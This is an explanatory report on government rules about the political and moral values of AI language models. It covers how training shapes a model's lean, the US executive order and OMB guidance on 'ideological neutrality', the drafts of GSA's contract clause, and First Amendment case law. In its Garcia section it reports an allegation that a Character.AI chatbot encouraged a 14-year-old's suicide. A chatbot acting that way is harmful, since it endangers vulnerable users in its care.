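# State Neutrality and Government Requirements on the Values of AI Models

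## How do governments set the values of AI models, and what might limit them?

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a request. People ask them about politics and morals as well as facts, and the companies that develop the models have a good deal of control over the replies. Governments now want some of that control. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. China requires providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights.

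A value requirement is a government rule or contract term about which moral or political judgments an AI model may, must or must not express. Three sets of principles that predate AI might limit such requirements: free-speech law, the ban on establishing religion, and the view in political philosophy that the state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

### Where a model's values come from

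"Values" is a loose term when applied to a program, so researchers tie it to the model's output. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values by the positions it takes on prompts that call for judgment and not just recall, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" rather than "What is the current immigration rate?" The researchers collected 50 questions on each of eleven topics and sampled five answers to each question. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The averages of those three probabilities are the model's "value" on that topic. This definition does not imply that the model believes anything. It depends on GPT-4o classifying the answers properly, and when two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, they found 92% agreement.

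Developers begin by training a model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and the model's answers tend to share the slant of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched one open collection and found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. When they trained an open model further on the scripted news, it gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. They also compared answers in 37 countries' languages and found more pro-government answers where media freedom was lower, though this is only a correlation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training data to 114 languages. A government that controls its press can apparently influence foreign models without issuing any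 rule about AI, and principles that limit rules will not easily apply to this influence.

Post-training is the later stage, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves and what it will say. The developer usually shows the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then trains it towards the answers that people or other programs prefer (preference optimisation). Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the effect on a model's values comes from the examples. They trained the same small Llama model on two popular sets of examples, neither compiled to teach political opinions. The probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 with one set and by 0.01 with the other, which also raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

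Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, produced such a lean on purpose. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and fine-tuned eleven copies of a small open model on mixtures that ran from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers. Among replies that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies. A modest imbalance in the training examples became a larger one in the answers, though the effect was weaker on questions that the training had not covered. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the lean, while direct preference optimisation, another common method, left most of it in place. A developer can therefore set a model's political lean almost at will on the questions it trains for, but can also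 produce a lean unintentionally.

Some developers publish a specification or constitution that describes how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It uses the document at several stages of training, partly to generate and rank example answers, and warns readers of a gap between what it intends and how the models behave. OpenAI, which has its own Model Spec, explained in March 2026 that it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users. In an argument similar to one liberals make about the state, the company said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of the social good, it would end up "adjudicating morality" for a great many people.

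A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, without retraining the model. It is also usually much shorter than a constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Anthropic's constitution is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Output filters are separate programs that check an answer and block or replace it before the user sees it.

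For legal purposes, the main difference between these tools is which users a change affects. A system prompt or filter can apply to a single customer, while a change in post-training affects everyone who uses the model unless the developer pays to maintain two versions.

### Four ways a government can act on them

Governments can put conditions in the contracts when they buy models. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention OpenAI's contracts with the US Department of Defense and its twelve-month agreement with Australia. They think it reasonable to assume that more such deals exist, because governments often keep the details confidential. Executive Order 14319 works through purchasing. Its opening section states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, but has a duty to be selective about what it buys.

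Regulation applies whether or not the government is a customer. It includes the European and Chinese rules and some US state laws. Colorado passed an Artificial Intelligence Act against discrimination by automated systems, but has since revised it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, considers the act an ideological rule and says it "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Supporters of such a law would call it an ordinary ban on discrimination. People can therefore disagree about whether a rule is a value requirement, as well as whether it is permissible.

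The third route is to enforce existing consumer-protection law. US federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In July 2026 the FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. It argues that customers expect an AI system to be objective and accurate, so a company may be deceiving them if it steers the answers towards an ideological goal without disclosing it. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied that models are not inherently unbiased, and that efforts to remove unlawful bias are "a Feature, not a Bug".

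State officials can also pressure developers, sometimes over a single answer. According to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), the attorney general of Missouri wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The letter accused the companies of disregarding "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is hard to treat as a historical fact, and the letter shows how easily a demand for accuracy can become a demand for a particular judgment.

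Last, a government can build or instruct its own model. Lu and colleagues write that training from scratch is very expensive but gives the government control over everything, including "the values and knowledge embedded in the system". A government can also adapt an open model, or license a finished one and do the post-training itself. Singapore has funded a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and institutions backed by the United Arab Emirates have built the Falcon models.

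*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on Switzerland's public-interest model, says that the model's developers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of eleven principles. They had another model score draft answers from 1 to 9 for adherence to the charter, and used the scores to train Apertus on controversial issues. In a survey on the principles, average agreement was 97.3%, excluding neutral replies. This is weak evidence of political agreement, because almost everyone favours "Preventing Harm" but people disagree about what counts as harm.

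### Three bodies of principle

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply it to federal, state and local governments. They are especially hostile to viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses rather than its subject, time or place. They are also wary of compelled speech, where the government forces a private person or company to make or carry a message. Officials can also violate the amendment through retaliation, which means punishing someone for protected speech.

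These limits bind governments, not companies. A developer that trains its chatbot to praise one political party does not violate the First Amendment, and a user who dislikes the answers cannot sue under it. The developer may well have First Amendment rights of its own, but their extent is unsettled. The American Civil Liberties Union told the FTC that some uses of AI models are speech or editorial activity under the First Amendment and others are not (ACLU, 2026).

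The same amendment contains the Establishment Clause, which forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion". At its core, the clause prevents the government from setting up an official church or preferring one faith to another. A state that made every chatbot teach that one scripture is true would clearly violate it. But most value requirements concern race, sex, history or politics, and anyone who wants to apply the clause to them has to explain why an official secular doctrine should count as a religion, or be treated like one.

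Philosophers including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin developed liberal neutrality, which holds, in different versions, that people reasonably disagree about how to live and that the state should not use its power to favour one disputed idea of the good life over another. Suppose a government makes its school chatbot encourage exercise. Neutrality of justification concerns only the reasons for a law, so the policy can pass if the aim is to reduce the cost of treating heart disease, but it fails if the reason is that an athletic life is nobler than a bookish one. Neutrality of effect is stricter and requires that the results favour no way of life, so the policy might fail whichever reason the government has. Perfectionists such as Joseph Raz reject neutrality and think that a state may promote ways of life because they are good.

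Free speech and non-establishment are legally binding on US governments, and courts can strike down measures that violate them. Liberal neutrality is a moral theory that courts do not enforce, so voters and officials can only use it as a reason for or against a measure. But because it is a moral theory, it also applies outside the US. People can use it to judge a Swiss charter or a Chinese regulation, even though the First Amendment has no force in either country.

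### One rule in three versions

Suppose a government adopted a rule that a model "must not present systemic racism as established fact". Systemic racism is the idea that laws, institutions and ordinary practices can disadvantage a racial group even where no individual intends it. This hypothetical rule is simpler than anything in Executive Order 14319, but the phrase "systemic racism" does appear there, in a list of concepts that the order associates with "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Under the rule, a model could still describe the research on, for example, mortgage lending and report that scholars disagree about it, but it could not answer that the matter is settled.

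The rule might come in three forms:

- Version A: it stands in a contract for an agency's own chatbot.
- Version B: it stands in the same contract, but the contract also reaches the product that the vendor sells to the public.
- Version C: it is a law that binds every provider.

In version A, the agency can readily defend itself with the government speech doctrine, which lets the government choose its own message without being neutral. The vendor would have to argue that the chatbot's words are not really the government's. In version B, the vendor can avoid the rule by giving up the sale, and the dispute is over whether the clause is an unconstitutional condition, meaning one that makes the recipient of a contract, grant or other benefit give up a constitutional right. In version C, the provider has no sale it can give up to avoid the rule. If it objects, it can leave the market or go to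 court, where it would argue viewpoint discrimination or compelled speech.

The first two versions may be hard to separate in practice. A vendor that can satisfy the agency with a system prompt can leave its public product unchanged. But if the agency's tests are strict enough to require new post-training, the vendor may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same altered model, even though the contract does not require it.

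The same three versions can be applied to a reversed rule, under which a model "must present systemic racism as established fact". Anyone who accepts one rule and rejects the other in the same version needs a reason besides agreeing with the politics. One possible reason is that the original rule forbids one answer and leaves several open, while the reversed rule requires a single answer. Comparing the original with a ban on presenting the absence of systemic racism as established fact removes that difference.

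The evidence may be another reason to treat the two rules differently. If research has settled the question, one rule requires accuracy and the other forbids it, so treating them alike would be a mistake. But then some official has to decide what research has settled, and free-speech groups object to the FTC's proposal on this point. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

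## What do the US purchasing rules on ideological neutrality require?

Since July 2025 the US government has been trying to write something like version A of the hypothetical rule, a contract term about the opinions of the models that its own agencies use. An executive order limits which language models agencies may buy, a White House memorandum lists the documents they are to request from vendors, and the contracts contain the terms that vendors agree to. The language about ideology is strongest in the order and weakest in the contract clause that the government's central purchasing agency adopted in autumn 2026.

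### The executive order

Section 1 of Executive Order 14319 gives an account of what has gone wrong with AI models and describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in them. DEI usually means programmes that employers and universities use to try to recruit and keep people from under-represented groups. In AI, according to the order, it includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex; manipulating how races and sexes are represented in a model's output; incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism; and discriminating by race or sex. These are very different things, and they may not all be faults. Anyone would agree that a model is wrong if it misstates a fact about race, but a model that "incorporates" the concept of unconscious bias may only be explaining a term from psychology.

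The order gives three examples from unnamed models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, but the order's requirements apply to large language models, which it defines by their "natural-language responses".

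Section 1 places no duty on anyone. The duties begin in section 3, under which agency heads may buy only models "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
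- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its answers, except where the user has prompted the judgment or it is "readily accessible to the end user".

The exception at the end is wide. If a user asks for a speech in favour of affirmative action, the user has prompted the judgment, so the model can write the speech. The meaning of "readily accessible" is less clear, but section 4 helps clarify it. That section describes ideological neutrality as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or similar documents. On this reading, a developer could deliberately give a model a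 political lean and still sell it to an agency, as long as the developer told users about the lean.

However, the exception applies only to the sentence about developers, not to the one about models, so a model that manipulates its answers in favour of a dogma would seem to violate the order even if the developer is fully open about it. The order does not reconcile the two sentences, and it does not define "dogma" beyond the one example.

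The word "intentionally" further narrows what developers are banned from doing. The ban probably doesn't cover accidental leans, like the ones that Bhatia and colleagues traced to ordinary training examples.

Section 4 also requires every new contract for a language model to include compliance with the principles and a penalty for noncompliance. If the vendor does not comply, and does not correct the problem within a "reasonable period to cure", the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service. The order sets no limit on these costs, which might be trivial for a stand-alone chatbot but could be high if the agency has to replace a model on which it has built other software. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

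These are all instructions to agency heads, so a vendor owes the government only what its contract says. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot therefore cannot sue under the order.

### The budget office's memorandum

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees spending and management across federal agencies, 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director issued it about three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

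The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word, but it omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" and does not mention DEI anywhere else. A contracting officer who read only the memorandum would have no reason to look harder for left-wing dogmas than for right-wing ones. But the memorandum is meant to carry out the order, and its omission does not amend the order, which still names DEI.

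Most of the memorandum is about paperwork. Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- tutorials, guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

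Large developers already publish most of this. A vendor can meet the minimum without changing its model, and apparently without testing it for political lean.

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use seems to need it, and Vought suggests that this may be the case for models open to the public. The longer list includes steps in training that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, any training that took place abroad, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memorandum gives the example of testing with "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for stricter gun laws, then for looser ones, and compare how readily it complies and how persuasive each argument is.

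Vendors evaluate themselves. They choose the paired prompts, run the tests and report the scores, and it is also hard to know whether paired prompts can measure neutrality. The memorandum contains no pass mark, no standard set of questions and no instruction for agencies to repeat the tests. Agencies must give their own staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which is the main outside check.

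Agencies can also ask about changes that a vendor made to satisfy the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". This wording covers the rules of US states as well as European and Chinese rules, so a vendor that adjusted its model for a state law such as Colorado's might have to report the change. The memorandum does not prohibit such changes, and an agency that learns of one still has to decide whether it conflicts with the principles.

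The memorandum tells agencies to label the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". The label is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation, so one bad answer should not be enough to end a contract. The label may also matter under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors for false statements that are material to payment. A vendor that misreported its bias tests could face penalties for fraud as well as the loss of the contract.

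Several kinds of model fall outside these requirements. The guidance exempts national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence, command and weapons systems but not routine administration such as payroll. OMB nevertheless encourages agencies to apply the guidance to these systems where practicable. Agencies need not apply it to models that they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check those models before use. The guidance also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work. Even for covered models, the principles may not matter equally. OMB notes in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

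The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies could still have to comply with it after the memorandum's guidance has expired.

### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other agencies buy through, so its standard terms can apply to a large part of federal purchasing. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, a revised draft in June, and the final text at the end of September.

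| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles | "Ensure" compliance with them | "Reasonable efforts" at factual and objective answers |
| Ideological judgments | No intentional encoding; DEI named as a dogma | No intentional embedding; methods listed; DEI not named | Ban removed |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
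| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It repeated the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily find out about, so a developer could not have made a political lean acceptable by disclosing it. The draft also applied to AI systems generally, not only to language models.

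The clause addressed the problem of self-evaluation by letting the government run automated tests at any time "using its own benchmarks". The vendor had to supply the tools for running them, but the government did not have to reveal the questions or the method. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train its model to pass, but it also means the vendor cannot know in advance what counts as failing. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the clause gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. It warned that the government might treat companies' tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideology.

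The revised draft of 17 June was narrower, applying only where a language model processes government data. It was stricter only in its unbiased-AI terms, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance and could no longer excuse a failure by citing the model supplier's commercial practices. But the government would have to reveal its benchmarks if it relied on biased output to take action against a contractor. The draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

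The June draft listed ways a contractor might embed an ideological judgment, from "training data selection" and fine-tuning to system prompts, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The draft did not regulate public products, but changing training data for one customer is harder than changing a system prompt, so this version A rule could have worked like version B in practice.

### The industry's objections

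*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many federal vendors resell models or build them into other software rather than developing them, and they complained that the draft made them answerable for training they had no part in. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold the platform provider responsible for everything those models do. It wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a governmentwide one.

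The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft's implementation of the principles "infeasible". It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for a model's behaviour, and to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones. It also asked GSA to delete the duty to report changes made to comply with other governments' rules, or at least limit it to changes that a foreign government had specifically requested.

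The resellers' complaint is the strongest of these, because a company that cannot retrain a model cannot promise much about the opinions it expresses. Vought had already conceded part of the point in December, when he told agencies to expect less information from vendors further removed from the developer. The objection has less force for developers, who control post-training, and Liu and colleagues showed how far fine-tuning can move a model's political answers. But even a developer cannot guarantee every answer, and the word "ensure" in the June draft made no allowance for that.

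A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using the feedback to reduce duplicate burdens and clarify obligations. In the final clause, GSA accepted an efforts standard, capped the decommissioning costs, and required contractors to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

### What the final clause binds a vendor to do

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final clause, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The remaining text is close to the truth-seeking principle. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It also "must acknowledge uncertainty"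 where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The grammar leaves it unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also applies to this last duty.

The contractor has some firmer obligations. It must tell the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases output bias or makes the model less truthful. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has cut the list of principles from the clause. A contractor presumably has to look them up in the executive order.

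The government keeps the right to test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use "at any time", whereas both drafts had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The government could therefore stop using a model that gives unprompted political opinions, even if the vendor has violated no explicit ban. Suspension is easier to impose than termination for cause, which requires the agency to show that the vendor broke the contract.

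Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with a vendor over it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought an administration could still read "objectivity" broadly to pressure vendors, but the shorter text gave it fewer opportunities to do so.

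GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from its published purchasing regulation. GSA's buyers must follow the clause, because GSA (2026) told them in April to follow deviation text in place of the codified rule. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts. Where it applies, it overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of government-wide contracts in November and to begin formal rulemaking afterwards.

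The final clause does not fit the executive order very well. The order still tells agencies to put terms in each contract "requiring that the procured LLM comply with the Unbiased AI Principles", but the clause's duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy is hard to read as such a term. An agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own wording.

The Pentagon has prepared wording for this purpose. In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the military's purchasing officials that compliance with the order and with OMB's guidance is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three accompanying templates. Officials use one to choose which disclosures a purchase needs, another lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third contains language for the contract. Military buyers can tailor the templates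 to the risk of each purchase, so two vendors of the same model could have quite different obligations. The templates bind a vendor only once a buyer puts them into a solicitation or contract.

No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract under these rules. The October reports by Will and Harper mention no such case, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the company's limits on military uses of its models, not ideological neutrality. The GSA clause is still new, and vendors that an agency quietly passes over may never learn why. A company could also change its model to avoid trouble before any official complains, in which case no contract would be cancelled.

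## Is shaping a model's values a form of protected speech?

A vendor challenging these purchasing rules under the First Amendment, or a developer challenging a statute, would have to show that the requirement restricts somebody's speech. The speaker is harder to identify for a chatbot than for a newspaper. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three possible speakers: the developer, the AI system itself and the user.

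The AI system has the weakest claim. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the First Amendment does not contain the words "human" or "person", and that the Supreme Court has extended free speech rights to corporations. But corporations consist of people who have rights, and according to the paper, courts are unlikely to grant such rights to a language model. Scholars who want courts to protect chatbot answers therefore usually rely on the rights of developers or users.

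### The developer as an editor

A developer's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labeling a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One appeals court largely agreed with NetChoice, while another held that content moderation is "not speech".

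The Supreme Court set aside both decisions on a procedural ground. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their legitimate ones, and neither court had done so. The justices did not strike down either law, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why Texas would probably lose in a dispute over Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

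Kagan relied on older cases about editors. The Court had held that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from candidates it had criticised, that California could not make a utility company include a consumer group's material in its newsletter, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade admit a gay and lesbian group. In each case the government was forcing someone to carry a message they wanted to leave out. Kagan reasoned that a platform also acts as an editor when it ranks and removes posts under its own standards. It does not matter that the platform accepts nearly everything, or that readers know a user's post is not the platform's own opinion.

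Texas said it wanted to correct feeds skewed against conservatives. The Court replied that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Governments can widen access to information in other ways, such as enforcing competition law. The Court had once allowed rules requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because the rules aimed to keep local broadcasters in business, not to change the mix of opinions. Texas also described its law as a ban on "viewpoint discrimination" by platforms, but Kagan answered that the Court uses this phrase for something governments may not do.

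The complaint that chatbots lean to the left is much like Texas's complaint about feeds. If training a model is a kind of editing, a law that made developers correct the lean would be very hard to defend under the First Amendment. Five justices joined this part of the opinion. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought it went well beyond what the Court had to decide and wrote that the only binding holding was that NetChoice had not yet proved its case.

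Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but doubted that every automated decision is an editorial one. If people decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm only carries out their choice, and the First Amendment protects that choice. Barrett was less sure about a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content. If a language model determines what is hateful, perhaps no human has chosen to exclude any particular view. Alito also asked whether an AI model's decisions are as expressive as a person's, given that even its programmers may not understand them. Four of the nine justices have raised such doubts about AI, but none of them has said how a case about chatbots should be decided.

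Post-training can resemble either of Barrett's examples. A developer that writes out the answers it wants on abortion has made the choice itself, while one that tells a model to "be fair on political topics" and lets it generate and rank the training examples has left much of the choice to the model. A developer can also train the model towards whatever answers users rate highest. The majority in *Moody* expressly did not rule on feeds that give users what they seem to want without applying any content standards. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* asks what happens if one algorithm both applies content standards and follows users' preferences, and finds the answer unclear. Most chatbots probably combine the two.

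A long published specification should help a developer's case, because it is evidence that people at the company made decisions about content. This would matter most if courts read *Moody* narrowly. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written by a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the Court signalled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose apparently drew a similar line, protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports the ruling and strongly criticises it. By analogy, a developer might have a better claim to protection for its model's refusals than for its ordinary answers.

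In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that what the FTC calls "steering" a model is what the Supreme Court calls editing. His example is Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic outlook. The argument seems right for a product with an open point of view like Truthly's, because customers are paying for the slant. It is less obvious for a general chatbot that its developer markets as having no slant.

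### Video games and the *Garcia* case

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) makes it hard for a government to argue that chatbots are too new for the First Amendment to cover. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. The Court said that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears.

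Like a video game, a chatbot produces dialogue and responds to the person using it. But nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance, as people usually do with a game's dialogue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida had to consider whether this difference matters.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that ran Character.AI, as well as Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the chatbot's users had a First Amendment right to receive its words.

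Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had once allowed to assert the rights of young men who could not legally buy its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them, or why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Conway found Barrett's opinion instructive and thought the output was closer to the AI tool that determines on its own what is hateful.

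Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the judge could only have questioned who the speaker was. He also suggests that the defendants relied on their users' rights and not their own because a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own publication may find it harder to deny being the publisher if it is sued for defamation. Developers who use the editing argument against a value requirement would run the same risk.

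AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objects that Barrett was writing about software that moderates posts, not software that produces new words. This is a fair criticism of Conway's reasoning, but it also makes *Moody* less useful to developers, because the majority was writing about selecting other people's posts too.

The ruling has little weight as a precedent because it is a preliminary decision by a single trial judge. The defendants tried to appeal early, supported by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, whose *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as an "integral and pervasive tool" for communication and finding information. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and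 Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway never made a final decision on whether the output was speech.

Other courts now face the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over OpenAI's First Amendment defence in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a Minnesota judge refused to block a state ban on AI "nudification" without discussing whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed.

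These suits differ from a value requirement because they concern harm to particular people rather than opinions. A court could hold that chatbot output is speech and still let some of them proceed. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) writes that the First Amendment probably protects AI output broadly, with the usual exceptions, such as defamation.

### The user's right to receive an answer

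Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that AI companies can have free-speech rights in what their models produce, because a company may use a model to create speech that fits its own preferences and ideology. But they think it may be unnecessary to settle whether companies have these rights, since users have free-speech rights too. They distinguish a user's right to listen from the right to speak. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of inflation is listening, while someone who has it draft a letter to a senator is using it to speak.

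The Supreme Court protected the right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), striking down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who were to receive the mail, not those of the foreign senders. Barrett noted in *Moody* that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a Chinese AI developer might have no claim of its own against a US value requirement, but its American users might have one.

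A user's claim does not depend on whether anybody at the company chose the answer. It also best explains why a value requirement is worrying. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that if the Constitution did not protect chatbot output, a government could require "that chatbots can only output things that recognize two genders". Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that if AI output is not treated as speech, the government decides what answers AI may give.

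One justification for listeners' rights is that citizens need information to govern themselves. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) gives this as its first reason for applying the First Amendment to AI-generated content. The argument is strong when a user asks about immigration policy but weaker when the user is having a romantic conversation with a fictional character, as in *Garcia*. That case was therefore a poor test of the argument, and a court that shared all of Conway's doubts might still view a law about AI models' political answers differently.

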